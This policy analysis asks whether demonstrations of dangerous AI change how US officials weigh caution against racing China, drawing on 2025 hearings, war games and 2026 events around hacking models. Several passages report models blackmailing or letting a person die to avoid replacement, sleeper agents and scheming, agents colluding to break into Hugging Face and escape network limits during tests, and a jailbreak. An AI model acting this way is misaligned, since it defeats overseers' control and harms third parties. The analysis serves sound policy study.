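On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on AI. A week earlier, in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), it had promised to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's AI centre; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

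Clark told the committee that, in a test, his company's model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. He said that models from every major laboratory had behaved similarly, though only in extreme experiments so far. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, more federal testing of AI models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies, especially in intelligence. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because the country also had to get safety right.

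The committee learned of a failure in an American model from Clark, whose company, Anthropic, had built it. Clark also told the committee that the serious danger lay in China. He had a reason to say this, because American officials see little of what happens inside Chinese laboratories. But Anthropic competes with those laboratories, and Clark offered no evidence that American companies could manage the problem once their models became much more capable.

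Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter. He called it disturbing that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said he shouldn't, because American companies do this research and publish it (transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He added that Americans would not find out if a Chinese model behaved the same way, and that severe risks could come from China. Dunn also asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown such "sleeper agents" to be possible, and that one of its teams would need about a month to check a single model for them. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

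Within a few minutes, a question about an American model had become a question about Chinese ones. Dunn made the change, but Clark's answer invited it. Clark, who was presenting the evidence, thus helped turn a warning into a reason to race, which critics of demonstrations usually imagine an official doing.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, made more use of demonstrations than anyone else. He played a scene from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a machine army. He cited another Anthropic experiment, in which a model could let a man die to avoid being replaced, and got Clark to confirm that it had sometimes done so. But he also showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and asked the committee to imagine it firing at an American soldier. When his staff asked Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek for a blog post promoting eating disorders, Claude refused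 and DeepSeek complied.

He saw reasons both for caution and for racing China. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe", and that he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values. He also said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. That day, with the alignment bill still unfinished, he and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a different bill, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models.

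### From fear to winning

The questions from Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, are the clearest case of the reaction that critics fear. He said that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then recalled two of Beall's warnings and concluded, "We have got to win."

Johnson had changed both of Beall's warnings. He credited Beall with calling this the most important national security challenge of the time. Beall's similar remark in his spoken evidence was about keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. Johnson also recalled him saying that losing the race could trigger a global crisis. Beall had said there might be a crisis if *any* nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one like China.

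Beall had tried to prevent this confusion by describing two races in his opening statement. One was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted the United States to win. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and to consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Johnson applied Beall's alarm about superintelligence to the ordinary contest with China.

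Johnson accepted that the country needed to get safety right but worried that doing so would slow it down. Clark disagreed, comparing safety measures to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Mahnken thought that too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow the country down, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. However, China's 2017 AI plan had called for safety rules.

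Fourteen members spoke. The table sorts them by what they mainly asked for, which takes some judgement.

| Main message | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Moolenaar, LaHood, Johnson, Torres, Hinson, Brown, Nunn | 7 |
| Win, and also set limits or prepare for loss of control | Krishnamoorthi, Moulton, Tokuda, Moran | 4 |
| Set limits | Khanna | 1 |
| Neither clearly | Carson, Dunn | 2 |

The calls to win came from both parties. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and expected the first country with superintelligence to become the superpower of the century. He didn't mention any test of a model. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, talked about winning mostly as a reason to train workers. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should need mandatory outside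 checks. Clark thought it was too early to decide because nobody had yet agreed on the tests.

Among the four who wanted both, two were mainly thinking of limits on China. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but said he was much less concerned about whether Americans would follow such norms. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI systems might soon do their own research in ways people could not always control, and asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall proposed a red line that would apply to any country, which was an AI system that can build its own successors. Moran agreed that this was critical, then repeated that the United States had to win.

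Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, made the case for shared danger most directly. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers.

### What the hearing can show

Only Krishnamoorthi and Dunn brought up experiments in which a model acted against people. One wanted both to pass safety rules and to beat China, and the other left worried but proposed nothing. Two people are far too few to show how legislators react to such experiments, and members of a committee created to compete with China aren't typical of legislators.

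The seven calls to win are weak evidence that demonstrations cause racing. The committee had announced its theme before anyone testified, and most of these members said things they could have said without the tests. Johnson is the exception, since he went from expressing fear to calling for a win within a few sentences, but he too may have arrived wanting to win. Stronger evidence would come from comparing these statements with what the same members said about AI before they heard of the experiments.

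Some observers found the hearing encouraging. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". thezvi complains of far too much obsession with beating China, but counts the hearing as progress. This is plausible, because members who had come to discuss competition with China ended up asking about rogue AI. The tests seem to have made them worry about controlling AI as well as about China.

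Members' statements are also a poor guide to what Congress did. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses whether letting states regulate AI would hurt the country in its competition with China. Beall said thousands of state bills would slow the country down, but he also wanted federal safeguards. Clark wanted to keep state rules as an option if Congress did nothing. Despite all the talk of winning, the ban on state regulation they were discussing never became law.

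### Scott Perry's citation

Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, described Palisade Research's findings in a House hearing that Palisade does not date. He named the organisation and told his colleagues that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote its code. That summary is accurate enough for a legislator, but it omits how much the models' behaviour depended on their instructions. His words show that he saw the finding as a problem of control, but not what he wanted to do about it.

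Perry also brought evidence of this kind to a hearing on 5 June 2025. The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a dozen documents, including a report he submitted in which Apollo Research found that leading models were capable of scheming. The hearing was about using AI to make government more efficient, and members spent much of it on fraud, old computer systems and whether to summon Elon Musk to testify.

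China came up there too. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked how the United States could maintain its dominance. Yll Bajraktari, who leads the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, replied that it should out-innovate China, spread American platforms abroad, and find ways to slow China down. Another witness called the arms race "an overblown metaphor", because scientific ideas cross borders and companies everywhere build on them. Burchett did not pursue the disagreement.

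Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, made the most forceful call for restraint in that hearing, and no demonstration prompted it. She said she had voted for a large budget bill without knowing that it contained the ban on state regulation of AI. She objected that the ban would suspend the states' constitutional role for ten years, and spoke of Congress's responsibility to children and grandchildren. Legislators' views on other subjects can shape their positions on AI, with concerns about federal power leading some to favor limits and concerns about China leading some to favor a race.

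Another hearing followed Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its AI to run most of an espionage campaign. Reactions to such an incident can reveal little about whether dangerous AI capabilities make officials more cautious or more eager to race, because anyone who responded by calling for tougher competition with China might have been reacting to the spying alone.

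### How far evidence moves a sceptic

The hearings record what people said, but not how much the tests changed their beliefs. Philip Tetlock and others came closer to measuring this in their forecasting study. They brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and looked for the evidence that would most narrow their disagreement. The best candidate was proof that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics expected such proof to raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

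That change is small in percentage points but large in proportion. By Bayes' rule, it implies that the sceptics treated the finding as about ten times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was not. Three independent findings of the same strength would take someone from 0.1% to about 50%. Findings are seldom independent, though. If several laboratories test shutdown in similar ways, a flaw in the method affects all of their results, so later findings should count for much less than the first.

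Incidents that killed 100,000 people would have moved them less, to 0.25%. By the same calculation, they would have needed seven or eight independent disasters of this kind to reach 50%. They may have moved so little because they expected governments to react to a disaster strongly enough to prevent a worse one. If so, their low figure reflects confidence in governments more than indifference to the deaths. A critic of this explanation doubted that even a ten-year global pause would solve the problem, and asked whether governments had prepared for the next pandemic after COVID-19.

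Whether a rise to 1% would change policy depends on how bad officials think the disaster would be. In the earlier example, a state could get 100 by racing alone or 50 if it and its rival both held back. With a 0.1% risk, it should hold back only if it thinks the disaster is about 500 times as bad as winning is good. With a 1% risk, about 50 times as bad is enough. Someone who takes human extinction literally could easily put the disaster above that threshold. A security official who thinks of it as a very serious accident probably would not, and would still favor racing after accepting the study's best evidence.

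The participants might dismiss a real finding by disputing its method, or they might be more shaken by it than they had predicted. The organisers also chose them because they disagreed about AI, whereas officials may have no settled estimate to change.

In an online discussion of the study, one participant suggested that security officials would respond to different evidence. If a company caught a model copying itself, officials might conclude that something odd had happened and the company had fixed it. They would take more notice of a new weapon of mass destruction, an attack on critical infrastructure, or a sudden gain in military capability. The participant was unsure of this, and added that such events would bring AI more attention and money but would make a weaker case for work on control.

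Dunn's exchange with Clark only partly fits the prediction. The blackmail test disturbed Dunn even though it involved no weapon. But he received much the same reassurance the participant had imagined, that a company had found the problem and was dealing with it.

Another participant in the discussion said that officials in Washington take warnings seriously when their own intelligence agencies have named the signs in advance and later report seeing them. Beall's classified testing programme could supply this kind of evidence. It would also keep the evidence from the public and from China, so it might convince American officials without giving China any reason to hold back.

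Public opinion is easier to measure than officials' opinions. Beall told the House committee that polling clearly showed Americans were concerned and wanted federal safeguards. To find out whether talk of a race changes these views, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to hear AI described either as a contest with China or as something that might escape control. Voters' answers would still be an uncertain guide to the views of a defence official, who has secret information about the rival and may take the blame if her country falls behind.

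### Forty-three war games

War games can show what people do when they believe AI is dangerous and a rival is catching up, which hearings and surveys cannot. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise, usually for eight to 12 people. Two teams play governments, typically those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses two policies and decides which AI research to pursue, and it can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

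*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced each other, and governments often supported the ones from their own country. The company teams spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners on it near the end of the game.

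Players faced three kinds of alarming events. The first was harm from AI that companies had already released. Teams playing governments usually reacted slowly and after the fact. Some were still working on misinformation or data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or getting close to building the most advanced AI. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early and then lost interest in later turns.

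The second was the discovery that a rival was about to deploy the most advanced AI. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked, often by hacking and sometimes with military force. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. This supports Katzke and Futerman's warning that a state might strike before its rival's project was finished. It offers less support for Hendrycks and colleagues' hope that the threat of sabotage will stop states from trying to win, because the leading side often carried on until it was attacked.

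The third was a warning about a team's own system. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

Many of the players would have believed that AI could escape control without seeing a demonstration. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and the five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members generally know and care a great deal about AI risk. The players still went ahead when they were playing a company or a government in a race. If officials behave the same way, convincing them of the danger will not be enough to make them cautious.

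Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI together in only a few games. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team cheated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the best results came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and making treaties with strict verification, though even then a dice roll in the game usually decided whether the AI was safe.

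The rules of the game help explain some of these results. Its designers wrote it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the slow government response was partly built into the game. The teams also had victory conditions to meet, and players know when a game is about to end. A team that breaks an agreement on the last turn faces no consequences in later turns, whereas a real government still has to deal with the country it deceived. The analysis also leaves out games from 2023 onwards that gave players a list of possible AI policies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players on government teams struggled to think of effective rules, and such a list might have helped.

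The evidence comes mainly from three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory. They also compared experiences as they went, so their judgements are not independent. They acknowledge these problems. A facilitator could easily misremember how often players lost interest in safety, but would probably remember whether any team had ever agreed to delay at the end.

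Watching simulated races made the facilitators themselves more cautious, although they were already working on catastrophic risks when they started. They became much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept that China might "win" if an agreement protected the independence of other states.

Players representing China in the game often acted more consistently than the American team to reduce the risk of catastrophe. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online, and none of the others was in China. The players were acting as they imagined Chinese leaders would, and real Chinese leaders might behave quite differently.

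The list of groups that played includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, but has no category for government officials, though some may have attended through other groups. An official with real authority would have more reason than a player to delay, because her own family would be in danger if the system failed. She would also have more reason to go ahead, because losing a real race to China would affect her country, while losing the game has no such effect.

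## Washington's response to the hacking models of 2026

Between April and October 2026, American leaders learned that an American model could find serious flaws in almost any software, that it had found some in the government's own secret systems, and that American AI agents had broken into a real company without being told to. These months are the best test so far of how demonstrations affect the US government, because leaders had to make real decisions, which players in a war game can only imagine. However, officials made many of those decisions in private.

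### Mythos reaches Washington

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

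Officials heard about the model before the public did. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials on how the model could help both attackers and defenders. Those briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the company had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

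Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that the new hacking abilities were "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. The company thus gave officials both a warning and a reason to race, as Jack Clark had done in Congress a year earlier.

The intelligence agencies wanted to use AI both to secure code and to find weaknesses in networks, according to a person familiar with their thinking quoted in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, saw huge potential for the government's own hackers. But she added that a flaw in an enemy's network might exist in American ones too, so officials who exploited it abroad would also have to defend against it at home. The Treasury also wanted access to the model.

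Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the government normally applies this label to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March, a month before the Mythos announcement, and contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in military work.

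Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design its model to refuse national-security tasks.

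The Pentagon's worry about control of AI therefore differed from that of the researchers who stage shutdown experiments. It feared that a model would obey its maker instead of the armed forces. A government with that fear will look for a more compliant supplier and has no reason to want slower development.

The dispute also hindered cyber defence. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reports that officials were wary of the subject, and several would not discuss it because of the lawsuits. CISA would normally have led the work of helping water, gas and power companies prepare, but the administration had cut its budget and staff and proposed further cuts. The administration's nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation.

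### An order postponed and then signed

By May the White House had drafted an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the draft asked for access between 14 and 90 days ahead. An order by President Biden had required some companies to share their safety tests, and Trump had repealed it on his first day back in office. Sixteen months later he was about to sign a voluntary version. Broadband Breakfast traces the draft to worries inside the administration that grew after Mythos.

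On 21 May, Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. Binkley's (2026) *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* quotes him telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* repeats a claim by the news site Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had pushed for the delay. Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that compete with Anthropic. The president's public reason was China, but if Semafor was right, some of the pressure came from businesses that would have had to submit their models.

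Twelve days later, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of national-security, military and civilian networks. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could check newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The NSA would secretly test models' hacking skill, and its director would decide which models were powerful enough for a voluntary scheme, under which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

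The signed order cut the longest period of access from a reported 90 days to 30 and dropped the 14-day minimum. The two limits are not strictly comparable, because the draft counted back from public release and the signed order counts back from release to trusted partners, which may happen earlier. Still, Trump's changes favoured industry advocates, who had feared that the draft would slow the release of new models. He also added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or permit for any AI model.

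The order combines caution with racing. Trump wanted officials to test dangerous models and protect hospitals and banks, but he also wrote of "global AI dominance" and of rapidly deploying the best and most secure technology. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership as joint aims. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says the order followed months of reported debate within the administration, so Mythos may have settled a debate that was already under way.

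Whatever its faults, the order came quickly, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. By comparison, the Joint Chiefs of Staff took 13 months after the Eligible Receiver exercise to order a task force for network defence.

### What Senator Warner was told

At a Senate banking hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that it took only hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

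On 23 June an anonymous official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had jointly tested Mythos as part of Project Glasswing. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the model identified certain weaknesses in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time.

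Warner described a series of successful break-ins. The official's account could be true even if there were none, since a model can find a flaw that it cannot use, or one that leads to nothing important. The official confirmed that the exercise took place and that the model was fast, but did not confirm that it got into almost every system. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner may have repeated Rudd's words exactly or shortened a more careful briefing.

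IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that the government has not disclosed which systems were involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model had to break in or started inside the networks, as it did in AISI's simulations, or whether anyone was defending the networks. A model with inside access and no defenders to face would have a much easier task than a foreign spy agency.

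In May some experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking were overstated. In June more than 100 cybersecurity specialists, including leaders from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the administration that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". None of these experts is known to have seen the classified results, and those who signed the letter wanted the government to restore access to Anthropic's newest models. If other models can do the same work, including some that anyone can download, the government also has more systems to worry about.

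It is unclear how much the exercise affected policy. The first instruction in the June order is to protect National Security Systems, which include classified networks. One would expect this if officials already knew the results, but the Associated Press did not report when the test took place, and a government would want to protect those networks first in any case. Warner's own advice in April was defensive. He hoped companies would speed up their repairs, and Defense One reported no call from him to outdo China.

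### The suspension of Fable 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version, with safeguards against misuse, of its more advanced Mythos 5. On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

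Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing, with the US government and AISI taking part, had found no method that broadly bypassed the safeguards.

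The company argued that applying this standard to all developers would stop almost every new release. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. This account comes only from the company, which was losing business. If it is roughly correct, a small demonstration led the government to take a product away from a huge number of people, when much larger demonstrations had produced only voluntary measures.

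The ban's terms suggest that officials were mainly worried about foreigners. The directive would have shut out a Canadian engineer working on Anthropic's safeguards, but it did not cover an American criminal who used the same jailbreak. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told IBTimes UK that a company could hardly do any more AI research if foreign nationals could not access its models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Like the earlier controls on chips, it could serve either safety or American advantage. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court and gave no detailed reasons for the directive, so outsiders cannot rule out that it acted on a grudge.

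Allied governments lost access without warning. Agencies and banks in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, could use only the older Mythos Preview. AISI lost access too. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said "every nation will be asking what they need to achieve sovereignty". If he is right, a measure meant to contain a dangerous capability gave friendly countries a reason to develop that capability themselves.

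The NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). Weeks earlier, Trump had put the agency in charge of measuring how well such models hack. Some officials wanted the model, others wanted to punish its maker, and for a time the second group prevailed. This fits badly with the idea that the security establishment seizes any powerful tool it sees. The ban did not end the Mythos line, and by October Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals.

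### The summer break-ins

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had been taking a hacking test and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations since April, during tests set up wrongly.

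These failures involved some of the best American systems, run by some of the country's most skilled engineers, so officials could not blame China or amateurs for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

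More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. The year before, OpenAI and Google had told the White House that state regulation would weaken the United States against China. Some of Trump's allies thought the leaders' warnings were self-serving, and a company that is already ahead does have less to fear from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Unless those allies were right, commercial interest cannot explain everything the companies asked of the government.

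Trump refused, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he also thought that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI. In his June order he had already told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking.

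That remedy suits a thief with a jailbroken model, but not the attack on Hugging Face, where no person chose the victim. Either Trump did not see the incident as a failure of control, or he thought the companies could fix it themselves. His advisers included David Sacks and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips AI developers use, so he would have heard commercial reasons to keep going.

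Congress reacted more visibly but took no more action. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the September recess until members had passed safeguards. AFP reports that voters were increasingly pressing for curbs on AI, partly because they feared for their jobs, and that the break-ins added to this pressure. Garekar expected no significant law before a major incident, and many in Washington evidently did not consider a break-in by hundreds of uncontrolled agents major enough.

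### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration had considered a firmer measure than promises. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models. In finance, such organisations write and enforce rules for their own members. The draft circulated inside the administration and then stalled.

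On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Auditors could still be a check on the companies if they are honest and have full access, because they might find failures that a company would rather not publish. But the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and company leaders and their employees had been asking for such a limit.

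Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. In a post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he wrote that it would make sure the United States "continues to lead the World" and would protect Americans' interests. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests AI models.

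The Force has some cautious duties. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter requires it to review how companies report AI breaches and hacks to the government, and to recommend a stronger federal response under existing powers. It must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play in overseeing AI. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump also wants the Force to consult consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

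Clayton's priority is clearly to be first. "The risk of not being first is high", he told the *Wall Street Journal*. He said that coming second would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that coming first would help the country deal with them. He has also called winning a national-security prerogative.

Clayton's argument is close to Leopold Aschenbrenner's, that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. But Clayton did not say when the United States would use its lead to slow down, and his president had just refused to slow down. Clayton also placed the danger mostly with adversaries, although the best-known failures of the summer had happened at American companies.

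### What the state did and what the companies did

The table sorts the government's main acts by the signs of racing and caution. The labels are judgements, especially where an act serves two purposes.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Force | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Compulsory for defence work | Racing, since it punished limits on military use, but it came before Mythos |
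| 21 May | Trump postpones the executive order | A presidential decision | Racing |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Both |
| 12 June | Government bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compulsory | Both |
| September | Trump rejects a slowdown | A refusal of limits | Racing |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Voluntary | Weak caution |
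| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | A body that coordinates and recommends | Both, but mainly racing |

AI companies chose almost all the delays in 2026 themselves. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reportedly dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions. Both companies also paused training. The government forced one interruption, the June ban, which it defined by nationality.

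The companies' caution also had limits. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and by the end of November AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies' leaders wanted a coordinated slowdown, but the government declined to impose one. People who stage demonstrations to persuade governments can therefore claim more success in 2026 with companies than with governments.

Most of the acts the table counts as racing are refusals to limit AI. Trump turned down limits and spoke about leading the world, but he did not start a Manhattan Project in response to Mythos or the break-ins, and none of the acts in the table put a large sum of new money into faster development. The government also kept the Pentagon from using the models of one of the country's best developers. If officials had concluded that AI would soon decide the contest with China, one might expect them to settle their dispute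 with that developer quickly, as Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged them to do in April.

### Who got to use the model

Some critics objected more to who received the models than to what the government did. Anthropic alone chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and most of the named partners were very large technology companies. Axios found that firms specialising in securing critical infrastructure, such as water and gas, were not well represented among them. These systems are hard to protect because, as one specialist told Axios, repairing equipment on a cargo ship or a phone mast is harder than updating ordinary software. As a result, the organisations with the oldest equipment and the least money were among the last to get help.

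Anthropic could reply that its partners make the software everyone else runs on, so repairs at Microsoft or in the Linux operating system also protect a small water company. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* on 22 May adds a second defence. By then the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the main difficulty had become checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Giving the model to more people would have uncovered more flaws without speeding up the repairs, and each extra user would have added another way for the model to leak.

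This is a good argument for restricting access for a short period, but a weaker one for a long period, because rivals catch up and can then exploit any flaws that remain unrepaired. Anthropic seems to have agreed. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. In October, Anthropic let individual security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

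The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Under Trump's June order, a developer and the government can choose together who gets early access to the most powerful models. Outsiders can't see how they choose, and the NSA's tests are secret. The same officials defend networks and break into foreign ones, so they have an interest in leaving some flaws unrepaired. A public regulator would have to explain its decisions, but the order rules out compulsory licensing, so access is concentrated, with little public oversight. IBTimes UK reported in June that the government had told the body responsible for vetting models to stop publishing its reports. CAISI did take part in a published assessment with AISI that summer, but it was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

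The government was more responsible than Anthropic for the neglect of defence. A company can lend out a model, but it cannot staff CISA or pay a town to replace its pumps. In the June order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, but he had spent a year shrinking the agency. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, had warned in April that meetings with executives are usually a waste of time unless agencies have people to turn them into policy.

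### Washington without the demonstrations

Some of what happened in 2026 would almost certainly have happened without the hacking models. Trump ordered a plan for AI dominance in January 2025, and the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons in February 2026. The language about leading the world hardly changed between 2025 and the founding of the Super Intelligence Force, so there is little sign that the hacking models made Trump more eager to win.

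On security, however, Trump changed course after the Mythos announcement. He had repealed Biden's testing rules and for more than a year showed no wish to replace them, but within two months of the announcement he signed an order inviting developers to hand over their models for testing. Reporters for several outlets connected the order to Mythos, which had alarmed bankers as well as officials. Without the announcement, he probably would not have signed such an order in June.

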